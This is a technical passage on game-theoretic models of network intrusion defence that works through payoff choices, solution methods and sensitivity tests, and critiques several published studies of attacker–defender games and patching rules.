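A cost that depends only on the attacker's choice, such as the cost of launching an attack, leaves the best replies of a zero-sum game intact but removes the guarantee on the defender's payoff. The guarded door game, for example, becomes zero-sum if the modeller halves the attacker's payoffs, credits the attacker with the guard's wages of 4, and credits the defender with 10 whenever the attacker tries the door. The defender never receives that 10, so its real payoff can fall from −3 to −11 when the attacker comes every night.

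### Patience and the passing of time

In later versions of the game, inspections can fail at unknown rates, and the versions differ in how they treat time. Suppose an attacker can choose between a quick route of 5 steps with a 50% chance of success and a slow route of 20 steps with an 80% chance. Success is worth 100, the attacker loses nothing if detected, and the defender can catch the attacker only at the last step.

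| How the attacker counts payoffs | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 80 |
| Discounted by 0.99 per step | 47.5 | 65.4 |
| Discounted by 0.95 per step | 38.7 | 28.7 |
| Average per step, attacks repeated | 10 | 4 |

A total payoff suits an attacker who doesn't care how long the operation takes. Discounting suits an attacker who prefers to finish sooner, perhaps because somebody may change the stolen password. A discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance at each step that the opportunity disappears. An average payoff per step suits an attacker who can immediately start again, since every step spent on one attack delays the next. That attacker takes the quick route even though it fails half the time, so someone who plans to keep attacking can look impatient within each attack.

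Steps are a poor measure of time if their lengths vary. A *semi-Markov game* gives each step its own duration, including any inspection time, and divides the payoff by the elapsed time. If each step of the quick route took 10 hours and each step of the slow route took one, the average payoffs would be 1 and 4 per hour, and the attacker would take the slow route. Dividing by time also removes an incentive to spread a loss over many short steps. But the modeller needs the duration of every step, and an intruder can set some of those durations, for example by waiting for a quiet weekend.

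### Working backwards with known error rates

In the supervised-learning game from Moothedath and colleagues' 2024 journal paper, payoffs depend only on how the game ends. The defender receives a fixed reward if it catches the attacker or the attacker quits. The attacker receives the same reward if it reaches the target or the defender raises a false alarm. The two payoffs add up to a constant, so the game behaves like a zero-sum game, and the defender maximises the probability that the attack fails. Inspection has no direct cost. The attacker gets 0 whether it is detected or quits, so it never has a reason to quit.

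When the modeller knows the error rates, *value iteration* solves this game. A state's value in this game is the probability that the defender stops an attack from that point if both sides play well. The algorithm calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

For example, suppose an inspection misses 20% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The defender can inspect only one of the nodes a flow might move to next. If two nodes both lead straight to the target, the defender inspects each half the time and stops the attack with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

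One step earlier, the attacker can move to node C, which leads to that position, or to node D, which leads straight to the target. The defender always inspects one of the two nodes and chooses D with probability y. It therefore stops an attack through D with probability 0.8y. It stops an attack through C with probability (1 − y)(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) + y × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.88 − 0.52y, where 0.9 is the probability that inspecting the wrong node raises no false alarm. The attacker is equally likely to succeed by either route when y = 2/3, and the defender then stops 53.3% of attacks. The defender inspects D more often because it gets a second chance to stop an attack through C.

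Larger graphs require the same calculation, a small linear programme, at each node. One pass backwards from the target gives the exact answer if the graph has no loops; otherwise, the algorithm repeats the calculation until the values settle. Moothedath and colleagues tested this on the reduced graph of the initial compromise. After 32 rounds, no value changed by more than 7.79 × 10⁻⁸.

The answer can still be far off when the change per round is small. If each round closed 1% of the remaining gap, the gap left after a round would be 99 times that round's change. That hardly matters at this threshold, but it could at the 0.01 threshold that Moothedath and colleagues used in their preprint.

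### A neural network in place of the error rates

If the defender doesn't know how often inspections fail, it can't do the backward calculation directly. Moothedath and colleagues train a neural network to predict the result, which is the value of each state under a given pair of strategies. To get training data, they simulate the game with random pairs of strategies and record these values.

The algorithm then works backwards through the graph. At each node, it gets the value of every pair of attacker and defender moves from the network, puts these values in a table, and solves the table as a small game. The researchers call this method hierarchical supervised learning. Their network has two layers of 1,000 units.

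They tested the method on a RAIN recording of a ransomware attack with three stages: gaining higher privileges, moving through the system, and encrypting and deleting the home directory. The reduced graph has 18 nodes and 29 edges. The method's values were close to the exact ones. A greedy method gave wrong values for 44.4% of states, even though it had the true error rates, and its mean error was almost 200 times as large. The network learned something useful about this graph, but beating a greedy method is a modest test when an exact backward pass is available for comparison.

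The larger difficulty is getting training data. A simulator needs an error rate to generate an inspection result, so in the experiment the rates are hidden from the algorithm but present in the simulator. A company without such a simulator would have to stage real attacks against many different defences.

With the same effort, the company could probably estimate the error rates. Inspecting about 400 known malicious flows would measure a miss rate near 20% to within four percentage points. Inspecting about 9,500 harmless flows, which are plentiful, would measure a false-alarm rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. The company could then use value iteration, which is exact for the estimated rates. The neural network would be more useful if the structure of the game were also unknown, or if the graph were too large for the backward calculation.

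*Learning Equilibria in Stochastic Information Flow Tracking Games with Partial Knowledge*, an earlier paper by Misra, Moothedath and colleagues, presents a method for a general-sum game with inspection costs and unknown miss rates. The method trains one network per player to predict that player's payoff, then improves the two strategies in turn. The networks are convex in some of their inputs, which makes the best strategy easier to find. The true payoffs may not be convex, because an attacker's chance of success can be the product of two of its own choices, which is neither convex nor concave.

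Improving the players' strategies in turn is also risky because the process can cycle forever, as it would in the guarded-door example. Misra and colleagues report convergence to an approximate equilibrium on random graphs and on RAIN data, but they have no general proof. The 2024 game drops the convexity requirement.

### Learning average payoffs

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* presents RL-ARNE, an algorithm that searches for a Nash equilibrium in average payoffs. Such an equilibrium exists in this game because the graph has no loops. Every attack must end, and the attacker then returns to the start, so the long-run average payoff doesn't depend on where play begins.

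At each step, both simulated players draw an action and observe the payoff and the next state. The algorithm compares the result with what it expected:

payoff − average payoff + value of the next state − value of the current state.

A positive error means the step went better than expected. The algorithm uses these errors to update the state values quickly, the average payoffs more slowly, and the strategies most slowly. The estimates of a strategy's worth should therefore catch up before the strategy changes noticeably.

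Each strategy update uses both players' errors, and a real intruder wouldn't report its own, so the algorithm must run offline. The simulator also needs the true miss rates to draw the next state, as in the neural-network method. "Learning" here means finding strategies using a model of the attacker rather than a live opponent.

The experiment uses the same ransomware recording and runs for 2.5 million steps. The payoffs are different in each stage:

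| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker completes the stage | +20 | +40 | +60 |
| Attacker caught | −20 | −40 | −60 |
| Attacker quits | −30 | −50 | −70 |
| Defender's loss from the stage | −30 | −60 | −90 |
| Defender's reward for detection | +40 | +80 | +120 |
| Defender's cost per inspection | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In every stage, the attacker's payoff is lower for quitting than for being detected, so no amount of inspection would make it quit. The defender gets a higher total payoff by losing stage 1 and catching the attacker in stage 2 (−30 + 80 = 50) than by catching it in stage 1 (40), even though the defence is meant to stop intrusions early.

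Another problem with the printed payoff formula is that it counts a completed stage as a loss for the defender only if the defender inspected nothing at that step. Taken literally, this means that a defender who inspects the wrong place while the attacker reaches the last target loses 3 instead of 90. A modeller who reuses the formula should apply the loss whenever the attacker reaches a target.

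As evidence of convergence, the paper reports that a weighted sum of the expected errors comes very close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sum is zero for any pair of strategies once the value estimates are accurate. Suppose the guard is on duty every night and the attacker tries the door every night. The attacker expects −30 and gets −30, so the error is zero, even though the attacker would do better to stay at home. To confirm an equilibrium, the modeller has to check that no alternative action would do better in any state.

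The paper also compares the learned defence with two simpler ones, one that chooses among the available actions with equal probability and one that inspects a target whenever the attack is one step away from it. The learned defence gives the defender a higher average payoff, and the attacker a lower one, than either simpler defence does, though the paper shows the differences only in a chart.

The comparison is limited because the attacker's strategy stays the same in all three cases. At an equilibrium, the defender's strategy is a best reply to the attacker's, so no other defence could do better against that strategy. A stricter test would let the attacker choose its best reply to each defence. The target-only defence is also an odd choice for comparison, because the model, as described elsewhere in the paper, does not allow inspection at targets.

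### Beliefs about a hidden attacker

The learning methods assume that both players know the current state, but a real defender sees only signs of it. In the multi-stage Bayesian game of Huang and Zhu, the defender doesn't know whether a user is legitimate or hostile. The defender starts with a probability that the user is hostile and updates it after each observed action.

Suppose 1% of users are hostile, and hostile users take a certain action 60% of the time while legitimate users take it 5% of the time. Each time the defender sees the action, the odds that the user is hostile rise by a factor of 12. If the observations are independent, three of them raise the probability from 1% to 10.8%, then 59.3%, then 94.6%. If only one user in a million were hostile, the defender would need six such observations to pass 50%.

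A hostile user who knows this can imitate legitimate ones. If the user takes the action only 10% of the time, each observation of it only doubles the odds that the user is hostile, and three observations raise the probability from 1% to 7.5%. But if the attack needs that action, taking it less often slows the attack. At equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by the rules of probability.

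The belief lets the defender use past observations, which the stationary strategies in the flow tracking game do not allow. An analyst could inspect a flow more closely after several signs that would each be too weak to justify an inspection alone. This suits slow intrusions if the logs go back far enough to contain the earlier signs.

Memory makes the game much harder to solve. With 30 nodes and four stages, a belief about the attacker's position is a list of 120 probabilities. There are infinitely many such lists, so a table with one value per state is not enough. Moothedath and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the state is known, and note that earlier work on partially observed games between attackers and defenders found only suboptimal strategies.

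Lanier and Vorobeychik take a more practical approach to hidden information in CyGym. Each side starts with a few strategies. The method solves the game limited to those strategies, trains a new reply for each side against the other's current mix of strategies, adds both replies, and repeats. It doesn't need to list every belief or every possible defence. Its weakness is that the learning algorithm may miss a profitable attack that a more skilful attacker might find.

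## Checking whether the payoffs can be trusted

A solver will return a recommended defence for any set of payoffs, including a badly chosen one. Four tests help a modeller find out how much a recommendation depends on guesswork:

1. Halve and double one payoff at a time, and solve the game again.
2. Change several payoffs together, especially those that push the result in the same direction.
3. Look for the values at which the recommended defence changes, and compare them with the plausible range.
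4. Keep the recommended defence fixed and change the attacker, including what it wants, what it knows and whether it responds to the defence.

In the first three tests, the modeller should record the recommended measures as well as the defender's expected payoff, because either can change a great deal while the other changes little or not at all.

### One payoff at a time, then several together

With the published values for the four-stage attack, an attacker who keeps earlier rewards will start if the risk of detection is below 17.3% per stage. Changing one payoff moves this limit:

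| Payoff changed | Limit if halved | Limit if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise (100) | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| Reconnaissance (200) | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Foothold (500) | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| Exfiltration (1,200) | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| Detection penalty (2,000) | 27.0% | 10.2% |

Doubling or halving the first reward moves the limit by less than one percentage point, so there is little reason to estimate that reward more precisely. The penalty matters most, but it is also the hardest payoff to estimate from system logs.

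Errors can also reinforce each other. A state-backed group might value the data more than the modeller assumed and fear detection less. If all four rewards double and the penalty halves, the limit rises to 38.4%. If the rewards halve and the penalty doubles, it falls to 5.6%. That range is much wider than any single change produces.

When there are many payoffs, the modeller can draw several hundred sets of values at random from the plausible ranges, solve the game for each set, and count how often each defensive measure appears in the recommended defence. A measure that appears in nearly every solution is a fairly safe choice. The count depends on the ranges and on whether the draws allow for payoffs that tend to be high or low together.

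These tests should also vary the discount factor. If exfiltration comes ten steps after the initial compromise, the factors used in Sahabandu's discounted game reduce its reward of 1,200 to 718 at 0.95, 68 at 0.75 and 3 at 0.55. At the two lower factors, this largest reward is worth less than the reward of 100 for the initial compromise. A modeller who varies only the factor to test patience may therefore also reverse the order of the rewards without noticing.

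### The 2018 case studies

Moothedath and colleagues ran two tests on their 30-node graph. Both used rewards the researchers chose by hand and assumed equal traffic at every node.

The first test tracked both players' average payoffs over the rounds of the learning algorithm, and both settled. This shows that the method can finish on a graph of this size, but it gives little evidence about the payoffs, since the algorithm could also settle on a poor defence. If the plotted values are running averages, they would flatten anyway, because after 10,000 rounds one more round can move the attacker's average by at most 0.4.

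In the second test, the researchers multiplied all the defender's costs by 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 6 and 10. The defender's expected payoff fell as costs rose, and the researchers describe it as "decreasing exponentially" at the higher values. They explain that the defender either pays more for the same protection or uses less of it, so that more attacks succeed. A modeller can't separate these two effects using the payoff curve without looking at its slope.

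The published game has the same best replies as a zero-sum game, which puts limits on the shape of the curve. If the solution is exact, the slope at any point is the cost of the current defence at the original prices. The payoff can only fall more slowly as costs rise, because the defender can cut back on expensive measures. It also can't fall below −2,000, because switching everything off is free and the attacker can take at most 2,000. A curve that became steeper on an evenly spaced axis would be a warning. (The seven factors are unevenly spaced, so plotting them at equal distances can make even a straight line look as if it is accelerating.)

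A local equilibrium can violate these limits. Suppose three settings cost 1,500 each and are worth 4,000 together, but nothing if any one is missing. Dropping one saves 1,500 and loses 4,000, so an algorithm that changes one setting at a time keeps all three. Dropping all three would save 4,500 and lose 4,000, leaving the defender 500 better off.

A simple case shows where the recommended defence might change. Suppose every attack must pass one node before reaching any target, and the defender makes a single decision to switch on everything that detection there requires. The defender is 4,000 better off catching the attack than letting all four stages succeed. The single-stage equilibrium then gives:

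| Cost factor | Cost with one rule | Defender's payoff | Cost with 30 rules | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 15 | −8 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | −2.7 | 150 | −75 |
| 0.5 | 27 | −13 | 752 | −376 |
| 1 | 53 | −27 | 1,503 | −752 |
| 3 | 160 | −80 | 4,510 | −2,000 |
| 6 | 320 | −160 | 9,020 | −2,000 |
| 10 | 533 | −267 | 15,033 | −2,000 |

The same test can make the defence look very robust or quite fragile, depending on how many rules detection needs. If one rule is enough, the defender inspects half the time at all seven cost levels, and would give up only if costs rose 75-fold. If detection needs all 30 rules, the defender gives up when costs reach about 2.7 times the published values.

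Scaling all the costs together also doesn't show which one matters. When there is one rule, it accounts for 94% of the cost at this node. Multiplying only the tagging and inspection costs by ten would raise the total from 53 to 83, while multiplying all the costs by ten would raise it to 533.

Another limitation is that every node carries equal traffic, so the test can't show whether the solution avoids busy nodes when quieter ones offer the same protection. A useful third case study would keep the average cost the same but replace the equal traffic shares with measured ones.

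### Attackers who respond, and attackers who don't

The simulated attackers in *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* choose routes at random. The graph comes from a real recording, but the researchers added the error rates themselves. The attacker's reward and penalty are both 1,000, so the attacker breaks even at a 50% risk of detection, which is also the rate at which the recommended defence inspects.

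If the penalty were 1,500 and inspection were accurate, an attacker facing this defence would expect to lose 250, leaving aside false alarms. A sensible attacker would quit, and the defender could then save money by inspecting less, so the recommended rate would no longer be part of an equilibrium. The experiment can't show this because its attackers don't react.

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, vary what the attacker knows. Their attacker is already inside a network and moves along an attack graph, which maps the weaknesses an intruder can exploit in sequence. The defender has a fixed number of sensors, returns at random times to move them, and doesn't know where the attacker is. A sensor always catches an attacker who reaches its node.

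The attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching a target before the defender returns, and the defender's is the negative of that. The payoffs include no stage rewards, detection penalties or monitoring costs. In the experiments, the attacker averages two steps per unit of time and the defender averages one return. The probability that the attacker has time for at least n steps is (2/3)ⁿ, which is 44.4% for two steps and 13.2% for five.

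The study considers three kinds of attacker:

- A fully informed attacker sees where the sensors are and plans around them.
- A blind attacker treats every possible placement as equally likely.
- A partly informed attacker has beliefs that the defender has helped to shape, for example by leaving misleading signs. The defender knows how such beliefs are distributed but not which one this attacker holds.

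Kouam and Rass find the best placement for each attacker on three graphs. They compare these placements with random ones and with a rule that guards the shortest path. The smallest graph, for a modular robot arm called MARA, has 9 nodes and 9 edges. The graph for MiR100, a mobile robot that moves goods, has 16 nodes and 24 edges. The largest, for a deliberately vulnerable demo social media site called Unguard, has 33 nodes and 57 edges.

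On the MiR100 graph, the best placement is the same for all three attackers. Most routes pass through the same few nodes, so knowing more gives the attacker few extra options. With one sensor, the shortest-path rule also picks the best node. With five sensors, the attacker succeeds 2.5% of the time against the best placement and 16.7% of the time against the shortest-path rule.

Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack, and no single node blocks them all. On this graph, the best sensor placements depend on what the attacker knows, so a defender who misjudges this may put sensors in the wrong places. The best placements reduce the attacker's success from about 37.5% with one sensor to 9% with five, while the shortest-path rule still allows 27.5% with five.

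Kouam and Rass illustrate the value of secrecy with a small network. Two short routes, through nodes B and C, each give the attacker time to succeed 80% of the time. A longer route gives 35%. The defender has one sensor. If the attacker can see it, they take the other short route and succeed 80% of the time. If the defender leaves false signs of a sensor at B and puts the real one at C, an attacker who believes the signs goes through C and is always caught. (The paper's version sends the attacker through the node they think is *more* likely to have a sensor, which contradicts its own formula. Swapping B and C corrects this.)

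The defender can also lower the attacker's success to 40% without deception by placing the sensor at B or C with equal probability, even if the attacker knows the probabilities. The study excludes this option because it allows only fixed placements, which the researchers consider easier to carry out. Their fully informed attacker is therefore a harsher test than one who knows the probabilities but not where the sensor is today.

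Two other assumptions are worth testing separately. The first is that the attacker is equally likely to start at any node except the targets, including nodes one step from a target, where an unguarded attacker succeeds two thirds of the time. This favours sensors near the targets. The second is that early stages cause no losses. If most intruders start at an entry point, or if early stages do cause losses, sensors further out could be worth more.

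The second is the attacker's speed. If the attacker takes four steps per unit of time instead of two, the chance of completing a five-step route rises from 13.2% to 32.8%. Long routes that did not need a sensor before may then need one. The Unguard graph is also uncertain, because an automated hacking tool produced it, and Kouam and Rass note that different agents within the tool produce different graphs.

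A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect should test each placement against all three. A placement designed for a deceived attacker could fail badly if the deception doesn't work.

### Testing defences on recorded attacks

*CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for deciding which software flaws to patch first. The simulated company has office computers, a public web server and industrial equipment. There are two versions of the attacker, both modelled on APT3, a well-documented espionage group. One follows a fixed five-step script based on past attacks, while the other updates its beliefs and changes its plans after each result.

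The payoffs for a single step are:

- Attacker: Σ over assets of (s/2)·V − cost of the action − detection penalty × confidence of detection.
- Defender: −Σ over assets of (s/2)·V − ψ × cost of the defence.

V is an asset's business value, and s is 0 if the asset is safe, 1 if the attacker partly controls it and 2 if the attacker fully controls it. The weight ψ determines how much costs matter relative to losses. The defender gets no reward for detection, so it never profits from an attack.

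These payoffs accumulate over time, which can inflate the losses. With a discount factor of 0.95, the defender loses a total of 200,000 on an asset worth 10,000 if it stays fully compromised. The printed objective also minimises the defender's payoff, so a modeller who reuses the formula should maximise it instead.

The defender has $7,500 to spend and the attacker $15,000. Jiang and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of five patching rules. Subtracting the patching cost from the value protected gives the last column:

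| Patching priority | Value protected | Patching cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the flaw | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 |
| Severity and likelihood of exploitation | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 |
| Value of the asset | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 |
| Risk relative to cost | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 |
| Adaptive rule (CyGATE) | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 |

The adaptive rule protects the most value, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that it performs best. However, the simpler asset-value rule is $261 ahead on net value, one of their own measures. The adaptive rule protects $3,120 more but costs $3,381 more, so it comes out ahead only if a dollar of patching counts for less than about 92 cents of protected value. Varying ψ would have revealed this threshold.

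The adaptive rule may spend so much because a quarter of its training reward depends on the number of patches applied, whether or not they prevent any harm. It also prevented every compromise more often than the asset-value rule, in 21% of runs compared with 11%. With 100 runs each, however, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 10 points either way.

The results table has one row per rule and doesn't separate the scripted attacker from the adaptive one, so a reader can't tell whether the ranking would be the same against each. This matters because a test that only replays past attacks can favour the wrong defence if real attackers change their methods in response.

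A small example shows how a replay can be misleading. Of 100 recorded attacks, 70 came through a browser and 30 through remote log-in. One defence fixes the browser flaw, and the other inspects a server that both routes use and stops 60% of attacks. In a replay, 30 attacks get past the first defence and 40 get past the second, so the first looks better. But the second is better if more than one in seven of the browser attackers switch to remote log-in, and the browser fix stops no attacks if they all switch.

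A replay of recorded attacks is more reliable when attackers are unlikely to change their methods soon. A criminal gang with a working tool may prefer to look for another victim rather than develop a new attack. An espionage group that wants one company's designs has more reason to adapt. The modeller can test each defence against the recorded attacks, the attacker's best reply to that defence, and mixtures of the two. If the defences rank the same in every test, the recorded attacks are adequate for choosing among them.

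### Evidence that could anchor the numbers

Incident records are the best starting point for estimating the defender's losses. They should cover clean-up time, lost business, legal costs and the stage at which the intrusion ended. Suppose intrusions that ended after the initial compromise cost a company $15,000 on average, and those that ended after the foothold cost $40,000. The $25,000 difference is a first estimate of the combined loss from reconnaissance and the foothold. This estimate could be too high if the intruders who got further had also chosen more valuable targets.

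Monitoring and repair costs are hard to find. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on fixing software flaws, says its author knows of no published breakdown of remediation costs. It cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures can support assumptions about how fast defenders respond, but not about what the response costs them.

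Public attack records can also be misleading about when exploitation began. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examines 3,756 dates that mark when attackers were exploiting a flaw. Of these, 2,401 are the dates on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and only 875 are first detections by decoy or monitoring servers. Exploitation may have started much earlier, so a model that treats such records as a complete history will underestimate how long attackers had before anyone noticed. The dates also depend on what collectors count as exploitation. In the study's first measurement, 40% of the dates came from one collector's decision to count published exploit code.

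Red-team exercises can measure how long each stage takes, which defences work, and how often the defender notices, but there are usually too few exercises for precise estimates. If the defender detects the testers in 2 exercises out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 3% to 56%. That range includes every break-even figure in the earlier table, so the exercises wouldn't show whether the defence deters anyone. Testers also have no reason to fear arrest or the loss of an operation, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how large the detection penalty should be.

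An attacker's choices provide some indirect evidence of its payoffs. In a single-stage attack, suppose a group keeps attacking when it knows the detection risk is 10%, but stops at 25%. Its penalty must then be between three and nine times its reward. However, it is difficult to establish that the group knew the risk and that nothing else made it stop.

Experts can fill some of the gaps. The modeller can ask them what risk of detection would make this group call off the theft, since asking for "the attacker's penalty" in abstract units is unlikely to work. An answer between 20% and 50% puts the penalty between one and four times the reward. For the defender's losses, the modeller can ask how much the company would pay to prevent each outcome. Experts should answer separately before discussing their answers, and should give ranges as well as best guesses. Including some questions with known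 answers also helps. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth for only half of these questions, the modeller should widen that expert's other ranges.

### Working with an order or a range

Sometimes experts agree on little more than how the stages rank in value. Suppose they say that each of the four stages is worth at least as much to the attacker as the one before, and that the whole attack is worth about as much as the penalty, 2,000, but they can't say how to divide the 2,000 among the stages.

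If a caught attacker keeps earlier rewards, the attacker is hardest to deter when every stage is worth 500, and will then start at any risk of being caught below 20% per stage. The attacker is easiest to deter when the last stage is worth the full 2,000, and will then start only if the risk is below 15.9%. Every other division of the rewards in the agreed order gives a limit between these two, so a risk above 20% per stage deters an attacker who has not yet started, whatever the exact rewards. Without the agreed order, the limit could be as high as 50%, because the whole reward might come at the first stage.

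If the experts are also unsure about the penalty, and put it between 1,000 and 4,000, the limit could be anywhere from 9.6% to 33.3%. Arguing further about individual stages would achieve little until somebody narrows the range for the penalty.

If that isn't possible, the defender can compare the cost of each mistake. Suppose light monitoring costs 50 and deters the attacker only if the penalty is high, while heavy monitoring costs 120 and always deters the attacker. An attack that light monitoring fails to deter costs the defender another 1,000.

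| | Penalty is high | Penalty is low |
|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 50 | 1,050 |
| Heavy monitoring | 120 | 120 |

Heavy monitoring wastes 70 if light monitoring would have been enough, while light monitoring costs an extra 930 if heavy monitoring was needed. Light monitoring therefore has the lower expected cost only if the probability of a low penalty is below 7%. The experts may find it easier to say whether that probability is above or below 7% than to agree on the penalty itself.

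### Signs of a bad payoff set

Some faults show up before anyone collects more evidence:

- The defender does better when someone attacks than when everyone stays away. The detection reward is probably too large, or it cancels losses that should stand.
- The attacker carries on even when detection is certain. The modeller should check whether quitting costs the attacker as much as being caught.
- The defender earns payoffs for activity, such as applying patches or carrying out inspections, even when the activity prevents no harm.
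- Raising every monitoring cost improves the defender's payoff, or pushes it below what the defender would get by switching everything off. If the formula is right, the solver has probably stopped at a poor solution.
- Splitting a stage in two changes the recommended defence, although the attacker's total reward and overall risk of detection are the same as before.
- The loss from a single asset keeps growing far beyond its value because the model charges for the same theft at every step.
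- The recommended defence changes within the plausible range of a payoff that nobody has tried to estimate.
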